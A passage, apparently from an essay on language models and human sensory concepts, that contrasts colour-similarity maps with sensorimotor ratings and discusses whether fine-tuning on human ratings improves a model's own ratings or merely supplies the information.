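But a colour map shows which colours a model treats as similar, while these ratings measure how much a concept involves sight, smell or movement. A model could arrange the hues correctly and still wrongly rate how much people experience flowers through smell. Human-like relations within one sense therefore don't imply human-like concepts of the things people perceive with that sense.

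The models' ratings are also answers, so a poor match with human ratings may partly reflect what the models express rather than what they represent. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on some of the human sensory and motor ratings substantially improved its own ratings. But as with the comparisons of numbers, the training may have supplied the information, not just taught the model to express it.
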